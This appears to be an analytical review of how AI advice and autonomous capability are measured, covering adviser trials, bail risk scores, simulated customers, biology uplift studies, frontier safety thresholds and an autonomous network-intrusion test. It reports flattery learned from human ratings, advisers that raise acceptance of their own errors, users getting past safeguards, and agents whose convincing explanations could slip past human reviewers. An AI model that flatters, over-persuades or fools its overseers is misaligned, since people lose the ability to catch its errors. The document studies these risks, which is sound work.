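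| | Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Phone support (τ²-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Advice at every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Advice when ARIA chose | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Strong model alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |
| Share of the gap recovered with ARIA | 68% | 44% | 81% |

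ARIA achieved this at less than half the cost of using the strong model throughout. In programming, it consulted the adviser about 2.8 times per task, compared with about 2.5 for the random schedule, so most of the 20-point difference must come from timing. Timing made little difference on the terminal tasks, which varied more.

Good timing partly made up for having less advice. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten consultations, about 55% of the programming tasks were solved with advice at every opportunity. That was more than ARIA had solved with four consultations, but at a higher cost. In phone support, the extra advice lowered the success rate.

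In 58% of the programming tasks that still failed with ARIA, the main cause was that the cheap model ignored the adviser. Human reviewers checked some of these cases and confirmed that the model had received relevant advice and not acted on it. Good advice can therefore go unused even without obstacles such as professional pride or other patients waiting. In phone support, though, the model ignored advice less than 7% of the time.

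The study used one pair of models from the same developer and only 40 to 50 test tasks of each kind. Its results may also carry over poorly to people. A language model can read a page of detailed instructions in a moment, so an adviser trained on that model's results would not learn that a worried phone owner needs one instruction at a time.

### Ratings, flattery and persuasion

A computer can score the results of programming tasks and tax returns, but it is much harder to find out whether personal advice worked, so researchers often ask people to rate it. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. They asked 161 people whose jobs involve advising, such as teachers and counsellors, to rate replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Reddit users without knowing who or what wrote each one.

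The raters preferred both models' replies to those of the Reddit users. They scored GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 for likely effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person and whether they would ask again. GPT-5 did slightly better only on a question about whether the reply tried to please the reader instead of being objective. When the raters ranked the replies, the two models did not differ significantly, overall or for long-term benefit.

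The results show that readers do not necessarily prefer a newer model's advice. They do not establish which model gave better advice, because the raters had not asked for help themselves and nobody tried to follow the advice. A plan to get up at five every morning may sound effective to a rater, but someone who tries it may give up after two days.

High ratings may also reflect qualities that have little to do with usefulness. In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised popular Reddit comments, either freely or according to raters' criticisms. The free revisions increased the average length from 113 to 317 words, and readers ranked them best overall. The revisions that followed the criticisms averaged 120 words, and readers ranked them last. Length may explain part of the difference in ranking, and a longer plan is often harder to carry out.

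This becomes dangerous when developers train a model on such judgements. Kumar and colleagues link flattery in language models to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their views. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser that learned, from scores alone, which reading level each of five simulated users preferred, and the resulting reviews matched that level 99.6% of the time. Reading level is a harmless preference, but the same training would teach an adviser to flatter if flattery raised the score.

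A reward for acceptance has a similar problem. Suppose that one adviser is right 90% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, while a more agreeable one is right 80% of the time and people follow 95%. If people are right 60% of the time when they don't follow the advice, they will be right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% of the time with the first adviser and 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79% with the second. Training for acceptance would choose the second adviser, even though training on the result would choose the first.

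Training on the result is therefore safer, but some danger remains. If a model is usually right, making people accept everything it recommends also improves the average result. In the running example, an adviser that raises acceptance from 70% to 95% for right and wrong advice alike raises advised performance from 81.0% to 88.5%. Its developer might see only the improvement and miss that people have become worse at catching its errors. The same persuasiveness would make results worse on a subject where the model is right less often than the people it advises.

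Developers can test whether a model helps people judge its advice by deliberately including some wrong advice and measuring how often they accept it. If people accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, their judgement has improved. If they accept more of both, the model has mainly become more persuasive.

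## Which measurement should guide deployment

An organisation with a new model can use it to replace a person, use it to advise them, divide the cases between the two, or not use it. Each choice depends on a different comparison.

| Choice | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Replace the person | Standalone performance against the human baseline, and against advised performance if advice is also possible |
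| Advise the person | Advised performance against the human baseline, and against standalone performance if the model could act alone |
| Split the cases | All three measures, separately for each type of case |
| Do neither | The human baseline against both of the others, after costs |

Published test scores usually measure only how a model performs alone, which is not enough for any of these choices. If the law requires a person to decide, the model's performance alone hardly matters. A model that scores 85% alone and raises people's scores by 10 points is then a better choice than one that scores 95% and raises them by 2. Time and money also matter. The software in the ALLIANCE trial saved doctors half their time, which may be reason enough to use it.

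### A trial with three arms

The most direct way to get all three numbers is to assign cases at random to a person alone, the model alone, or a person with the model. This makes the three groups similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

Testing the model alone is easy when each case has an answer that someone can check. For example, a model can read every X-ray in the background without affecting any patient. Testing is much harder when the decision changes what happens next, as in bail hearings, because we see the result of the model's decision only if somebody carries it out. The test also needs to give the model realistic information. A model that replaces a triage nurse will have to work from what patients tell it, not from doctors' written descriptions like those in Bean and colleagues' trial.

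Researchers can randomise cases, so that the same doctor handles some with the model and others without it, or they can randomise people. Randomising cases cancels out differences between doctors, but a doctor may learn something from the model and use it in the other cases, which would make the uplift look too small.

The analysis has to count everyone who was assigned the advice, including those who ignored it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases are easy and 40 are hard, and that people get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If the advice has no effect, they get 66% right overall with or without it. Suppose also that their answers match the advice in 50 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones. They are then right in 80% of the cases where they appear to have followed the advice and in 45% of the others, so comparing those two figures would make useless advice appear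 to add 35 percentage points.

An average over everyone can still hide opposite effects, as it did with the business assistant in Kenya. A hypothetical support centre has equal numbers of new and experienced staff, who get the same mix of cases.

| Cases solved | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | 50% | 75% | 72% |
| Experienced staff | 80% | 75% | 78% |
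| Average | 65% | 75% | 75% |

On the averages, replacing the staff and advising them look equally good. But the centre would do better to give the new staff's cases to the model and let experienced staff work without it, which would solve 77.5%. (It would then need some other way to turn new staff into experienced ones.)

Researchers need to measure skill before anyone uses the model, since the model may change how well people perform. They also need about four times as many participants to estimate the difference in uplift between two equal groups as precisely as they would estimate the average uplift.

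### The court experiment in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make these comparisons where a three-arm trial was not possible. It uses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people who have just been arrested. At the first hearing, a judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. The assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

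The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The algorithm never decided a case, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they had seen it and 69.9% of the time when they had not, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the court might have concluded that its judges followed three-quarters of the advice.

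Ben-Michael and colleagues test whether the advice improved decisions by looking at two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. Random assignment still lets them compare how often it happens with and without the advice, because the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is about the same in both groups.

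Suppose that share is 75 in every 100. If judges release 60 of the 75 without the score and 62 with it, they impose unnecessary bail on 15 people without it and 13 with it. The researchers do not know that the number is 75, but the difference is 2 whatever it is. So, with each term measured as a share of all defendants,

change in error rate = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and did not offend)

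The recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the judges' error rate, or to either kind of error separately.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm alone is harder. In the group without scores, the judge and the algorithm made the same choice in about 70 of every 100 cases, so neither did better there. In another 21, the judge released somebody when the algorithm would have required bail, and the records show how that person behaved. In the remaining 9, the judge required bail when the algorithm would have released the person, so nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range, assuming at one end that all of these people would have offended and at the other that none would, and use the other half of the trial to narrow it.

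Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. Which system is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a release followed by a crime. For new crimes, judges without the score do better if the unnecessary order is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio the result is unclear, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favours the algorithm. The longer preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), puts the threshold at 0.35 for violent crimes, so the judges do better there even if the two errors are equally bad.

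These results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm did better than 90% of the judges in another city. But that comparison used the same release rate for judges and algorithm, while the Wisconsin algorithm would have required bail in 37% of cases and the judges required it in 25%. The Wisconsin algorithm may have predicted behaviour reasonably well but been too strict. A court deciding whether to let an algorithm make its decisions has to test the whole rule, including the cut-off, but it should also check whether a different cut-off would fix the problem.

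Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the best rule would show judges the recommendation only when the scores for missed court dates and new crimes are both fairly high and the assessment also includes a warning of violence. This rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found that the scores changed judges' decisions but had no significant effect on outcomes. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, judges released 45% without bail when they had the assessment and 58% when they did not. Among all defendants, 28% of those whose judges had the assessment were involved in a new crime, compared with 27% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did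 not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions, always followed, would have prevented little crime. Counting errors as Ben-Michael and colleagues do can hide this problem, because requiring bail from someone who will offend anyway counts as a correct decision. The earlier *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) separates people who would offend only if released from those who would offend either way, but this requires stronger assumptions.

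### Authority or advice

Economists have studied a similar choice between letting an expert decide and only asking for advice. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), a manager knows less than an expert who wants a slightly different outcome. Dessein shows that the manager should delegate the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

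Suppose the best number of items to order is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The expert knows the number but always wants to order 10 more. The loss from a mistake is the square of the error. If the expert decides, every order is 10 too high, for a loss of 100.

If the expert only advises, the manager cannot trust an exact number, because the expert would gain by exaggerating. The expert can credibly say only whether the best number is above or below 30. The manager then orders 65 or 15, at an average cost of 308. The table shows the same calculation for larger conflicts.

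| Extra items the expert wants | Cost if the expert decides | Cost if the expert advises | Cost with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 308 | 833 |
| 20 | 400 | 608 | 833 |
| 30 | 900 | 833 | 833 |

Delegation works better than advice until the expert wants about 29 extra items, which is the standard deviation of the manager's uncertainty. By then the advice is worthless because the manager can't believe any of it.

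With an AI model, the conflict is the difference between what the model learned to aim for and what the organisation wants. A model's advice can also lose value through delay, misreading or poor selection, even when nobody exaggerates. If the organisation scores everything by its own goals, standalone performance already reflects any harm from the conflict, so delegation is better when standalone performance is higher than advised performance. In the running example, the model gets 90% right alone and a person who accepts 70% of its advice gets 81% right, so the model should decide unless its goals cause more than 9 points of harm that the test didn't measure.

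That exception matters because an organisation may not know what a model is aiming for. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) extend the theory to an expert whose bias is uncertain, and find that keeping control and asking for advice can then be better than delegating. The advantage of delegation can also disappear when there are only two options. In *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014), an uninformed manager who has to approve or refuse a project does equally well by delegating or taking advice if the expert's bias is small. The manager only needs to know which option to choose, so coarse advice is enough.

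Many organisations prefer a compromise in which the model decides but a person can veto the decision. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But the manager in his theory has no information of their own, and a veto is more useful to someone who has some, such as the packers at Alibaba.

People may also stop gathering such information if the model is going to decide anyway. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. When an organisation needs a person's effort, it has more reason to give that person the authority to decide, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. A short trial could miss this drop in effort, because people who have always checked each case themselves may take months to stop.

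### How FDA tests medical software

The FDA, the US medical device regulator, asks for different evidence about software depending on what it does. In a standalone test of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the maker compares the marks with the known findings. In a clinical performance study, several radiologists read many of the same scans with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. Using several radiologists as well as many scans helps show whether the benefit would extend to other radiologists.

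Both tests are useful for an adviser. The standalone test can show where the software fails, for example on small tumours, and the study with radiologists shows whether they recognise those failures. But in some of these studies, the radiologist reads a scan alone and then reads it again with the software's marks, and a second look can improve accuracy even without the marks. The radiologists also know that their decisions will not affect a patient, so they may take more or less care than usual.

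A standalone test carries more weight if no clinician will interpret the result. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading them. The main study tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff at those sites took the photographs, so the study also tested the work that people would still do.

### Simulated users as a substitute

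Trials with people are expensive, so developers often test models on simulated users, which can cost less than a cent per conversation. However, switching simulators can change the result as much as switching to a new version of the model.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a customer-service agent on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

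Newer service models have not solved the problem. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks with each of seven simulated customers, and the model's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated customer. Without the simulator that produced the lowest score, the range is about half as wide, from 72.0% to 79.6%. On the phone-repair tasks alone, GPT-5.5 scored between 83.3% and 96.5%, compared with 98% in OpenAI's test.

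A model can also succeed when the test is faulty. Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations, most often by giving information before the model asked for it. This barely affected the scores, but it saved the model part of the work the task was meant to test. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

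*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer, using 165 airline and retail tasks. The service model, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. It did worse with four models built to imitate people or users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

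The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators typically gave full details at once and calmly tried something else after a mistake, while people gave less information and sometimes complained. An adviser has to ask good questions when customers leave out details or get frustrated, so testing with a simulator that doesn't do these things overstates how well advice will work.

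Simulators also rated the service more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. The automatic scoring also disagreed with people, who thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer cannot always see whether the right change was made to their account.

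A simulator can also produce a nearly correct average while being wrong about particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the model's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants, it averaged 45.2%. But on tasks where the model had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%, its rate with people was 39.0%. Part of the first difference is probably chance, because a model can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second difference, although there were only three tasks at each level.

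The model also succeeded more often with participants who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with those who spoke African American English (39.4%), and the gap grew to almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of the failures to the customer when the customer was human and 40% when it was simulated. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore spend too much effort on fixing the model's mistakes and too little on helping people avoid theirs.

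Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable tests and broad comparisons between models. If a simulator raises every model's score by about 10 points, it will still rank them correctly. They suggest testing many models in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Confirming that one model succeeds 75% of the time and another 65% would take about 330 human conversations with each, which most developers can afford.

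A ranking based on simulated customers is least reliable when the models differ in how well they deal with difficult users. Suppose one model asks good questions and succeeds with 70% of people, while another asks few questions and succeeds with 60%. With a simulated customer who volunteers everything, the first might score 78% and the second 80%, so a developer relying on the simulation would choose the worse adviser.

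### Trials that test outdated models

A serious objection to human trials is that the model may be obsolete before the results are available. The court in Dane County randomised cases from 2017 to 2019, followed them for two years and received the final report in January 2024. Trials of language models are faster but have the same problem. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes an experiment that used GPT-4, which predates the current generation of reasoning models. The article suggests that the productivity gains in the experiment are therefore probably a minimum.

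That is plausible for drafting text but not a safe rule for advice in general. A better model can be more persuasive when it is wrong, and people may reject its correct advice as often as before. In the same experiment, most of the gains disappeared without training that steered judges towards suitable tasks. Findings about what people need to use a model well may stay relevant longer than estimates of the uplift's size.

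Researchers can also reuse the data from an old trial. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues can test any algorithm that can make a recommendation from the recorded facts. They had Llama 3, released years after the hearings, decide the same cases, and found that it would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges. A court could test each new model this way within days. However, this compares the new model acting alone with the judges in the old trial. Finding out how judges would respond to the new model's advice would require a new trial.

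A trial can be short when results come in quickly. Alibaba tested its new packing program on more than 780,000 packages in two weeks. An organisation can also keep the trial running after deployment by withholding the model from a small random share of cases. Suppose a support centre handles 1,000 cases a day and its staff solve 65% alone and 75% with the model's advice. If it withholds the advice from 5% of cases, it can expect to detect the difference in about four days, while its overall success rate falls by half a percentage point. The centre can then repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model.

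## Which measurement should guide oversight and risk assessment

A support centre can judge a model by how well its average employee performs with it. Someone assessing whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe needs to know what the most capable user could do with it, or what the model could do by itself, even if most people would get nothing out of it. Average performance isn't enough here because a single success may cause all the damage.

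In an invented example, 1,000 people each try to do something very harmful, and only 10 of them have the relevant skills. Each of the 10 has a 1% chance of success without a model and a 10% chance with one. The other 990 fail either way. The average success rate then rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, an uplift of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no trial of ordinary size would detect. But

chance that at least one person succeeds = 1 − (1 − chance for each skilled person)^10

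and this rises from about 10% to 65%.

Sampling people at random is also a poor way to find the most capable users. If one person in 100 can get exceptional results from a model, a group of 77 random participants has a 46% chance of including nobody like that. An assessor can instead recruit skilled people and train them, or test the model alone. When a model can do a whole task by itself, its standalone performance is roughly the minimum a capable user can achieve, since that user can always hand it the task. A chatbot can't carry out physical laboratory work, so researchers have to test people on those tasks.

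### A laboratory trial with novices

Very few public trials have done this on a useful scale. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both language models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

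Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that represent parts of producing a virus. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

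The main outcome was whether a participant finished a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the models helped.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached that stage. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval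 from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who consulted them submitted their first requests sooner, but asked for the right materials about as often as the others. Over the weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that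 models would have helped.

### Biology questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when people worked entirely on a computer. Novices attempted eight sets of difficult biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

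The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert score.

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues report in their comparison with experts and with models working alone.

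| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

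On the pathogen test, the novices using models scored as well as the average model working alone, which closed the whole gap between that model and people without models. On the molecular biology test, they scored about half as high as a model working alone, although they could have asked it the same questions. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Unlike the physicians who followed wrong labels, many of these novices apparently trusted the models too little.

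Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, is the clearest example of complementarity but the least secure. A few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Novices did no better with the models on a long virology task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Every participant, but none of the models, had received the main research paper on the subject. Participants' access to the paper probably left little for a model to contribute.

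### Why the results differ

A correct answer completed the task in the computer study, but participants in the laboratory still had to carry it out, notice if something had gone wrong and keep going for days. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument, which may be why participants valued YouTube highly.

The participants in the laboratory also had to work out what to ask, whereas those in the computer study could give a model the researchers' questions nearly word for word. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, like the people in Bean and colleagues' trial who left symptoms out of their first message. A photograph might have supplied some of the missing details, but 40% of the model group in the laboratory never uploaded one.

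Low statistical power probably explains only part of the difference between the results of the laboratory trial and the computer tasks. An effect as large as the one on the computer tasks, an odds ratio of 4.16, would have raised completion of the core sequence 3.4-fold, from 6.6% in the internet group to about 23%. The upper limit of the laboratory trial's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.62. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, but its results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one on the computer tasks.

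The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Each person served as their own comparison, but ten people are too few to conclude much about novices in general. Some participants also had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer technical tasks. The researchers assigned them to a condition at random, but each person typically did only one task, so each comparison includes few people.

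Both studies are evidence against using exam-style scores to measure what a novice can do with a model's help. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Yet models from the same period gave the novices in the laboratory no detectable advantage in finishing the core sequence. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in such tests in technical language, and that an expert can also recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question. Even when a high score shows that a model has the knowledge, a novice may be unable to get at it or use it.

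A low score is more reassuring than a high one is alarming, because a model that cannot answer the questions can give people less help. Still, the results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that people working with several models for a long time may do better than any of those models does in a single attempt.

Neither study measured the most capable user. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since better tools, more practice and newer models could change those results. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far stronger. However, it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would have made the project harder for both groups. The 5.2% figure is good evidence about ordinary novices using the models of that time, but very weak evidence about a skilled team now.

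Evaluators should turn safeguards off to measure what a model can contribute, but to measure risk to the public they also need to include how often determined users get past those safeguards. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in doing so.

### What the safety frameworks measure

The leading developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. Some thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and others what it can do by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes both kinds, as do OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI, for example, defines its highest level for cyberattacks by what a model can do "without human intervention". The table includes the 2025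 wording for Google DeepMind and for two of the OpenAI thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Uplift for novices |
| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Help that replaces a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Uplift for skilled teams |
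| Anthropic: misalignment | Enough autonomy, subterfuge and access to make serious sabotage plausible | Standalone performance, and what the model has access to |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Standalone performance, or the output of people and models together |
| OpenAI: biology, "High" (2025) | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Uplift for novices |
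| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, "High" (2025) | The equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Uplift for researchers |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Standalone performance |
| Google DeepMind: weapons and cyberattacks (2025) | Enough uplift to attackers to cause severe additional harm | Uplift for attackers |
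| Google DeepMind: automated AI research (2025) | Fully automating the work of any team at Google that improves AI | Standalone performance |

The laboratory trial is directly relevant to the thresholds about novices but has almost no bearing on Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A test for that threshold would need skilled participants, because it would have to measure whether the model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The version history in Anthropic (2026) shows that an earlier threshold, added in 2025, covered substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states.

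An uplift threshold also needs a fixed baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 5% of teams succeed with models from 2023, 14% with models already on the market, and 16% with a new model. The new model adds 2 percentage points to what is already available, but 11 to the 2023 baseline. If every developer measured only the addition to the current market, each release could look harmless while the total risk kept rising.

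The smaller number still matters when deciding whether to withhold the new model. If 14% of teams would succeed without it, withholding it lowers the success rate by only 2 percentage points. Anthropic calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report.

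Uplift is hardly relevant to misalignment, because the danger is that the model itself will act against people's wishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly treats misalignment as an "autonomy threat model", and its argument begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the threshold in the policy also depends on how heavily people rely on a model and what they let it access. A company can therefore move an unchanged model across the threshold by giving it access to more of the company's systems.

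There are two ways to cross the threshold for automated research, and they call for different measurements. The first is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which depends on the models' standalone performance. The second is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. If progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power per year, the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). That rate comes from researchers and models working together, so a test of the model alone could miss it. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach it, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

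By November 2026, the two kinds of evidence had already led to different conclusions. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet it. Both judgements can be true, because one is about the direction of the whole company and the other is about a single model.

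### Attacks without a person

A model may need no user beyond the person who starts it to carry out a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described such a case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

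Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

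An uplift trial would have been the wrong test. If the participants were novices, the result would depend partly on whether they knew to let the model work without interfering. If they were experts who could already break into such a network, the model might not raise their success rate. For example, if an expert succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, taking a month for each, and a model working alone is equally successful, uplift in the success rate is zero. But the expert can make only 12 attempts a year, while $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The danger has grown because attacks no longer depend on how many experts there are or how much time they have.

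Testing the model alone is also much easier. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. The laboratory trial needed 153 people and eight weeks, and it could not rule out that AI advice had doubled participants' success rate.

However, the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Against alert defenders, a model might fail alone, while an expert who knows how to avoid attention might succeed with its advice. How well experts perform with the model's advice would then be the better measure of risk.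 An assessor who does not know in advance whether the model alone or the advised expert will perform better has to test both.

Partial results can give earlier warning than success rates. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. Counting only complete successes would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first step. The 22 stages in the laboratory trial also showed signs of progress that the completion rate did not show.

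### Approval as advised decision-making

Many organisations try to limit the risk from an AI agent by having a person review what it proposes. The agent then acts as an adviser to that person. It recommends an action, usually with an explanation, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. How well this works depends on both the agent and the reviewer. A reviewer who reliably catches one model's mistakes may miss another's if those mistakes are subtler or the explanations are more convincing.

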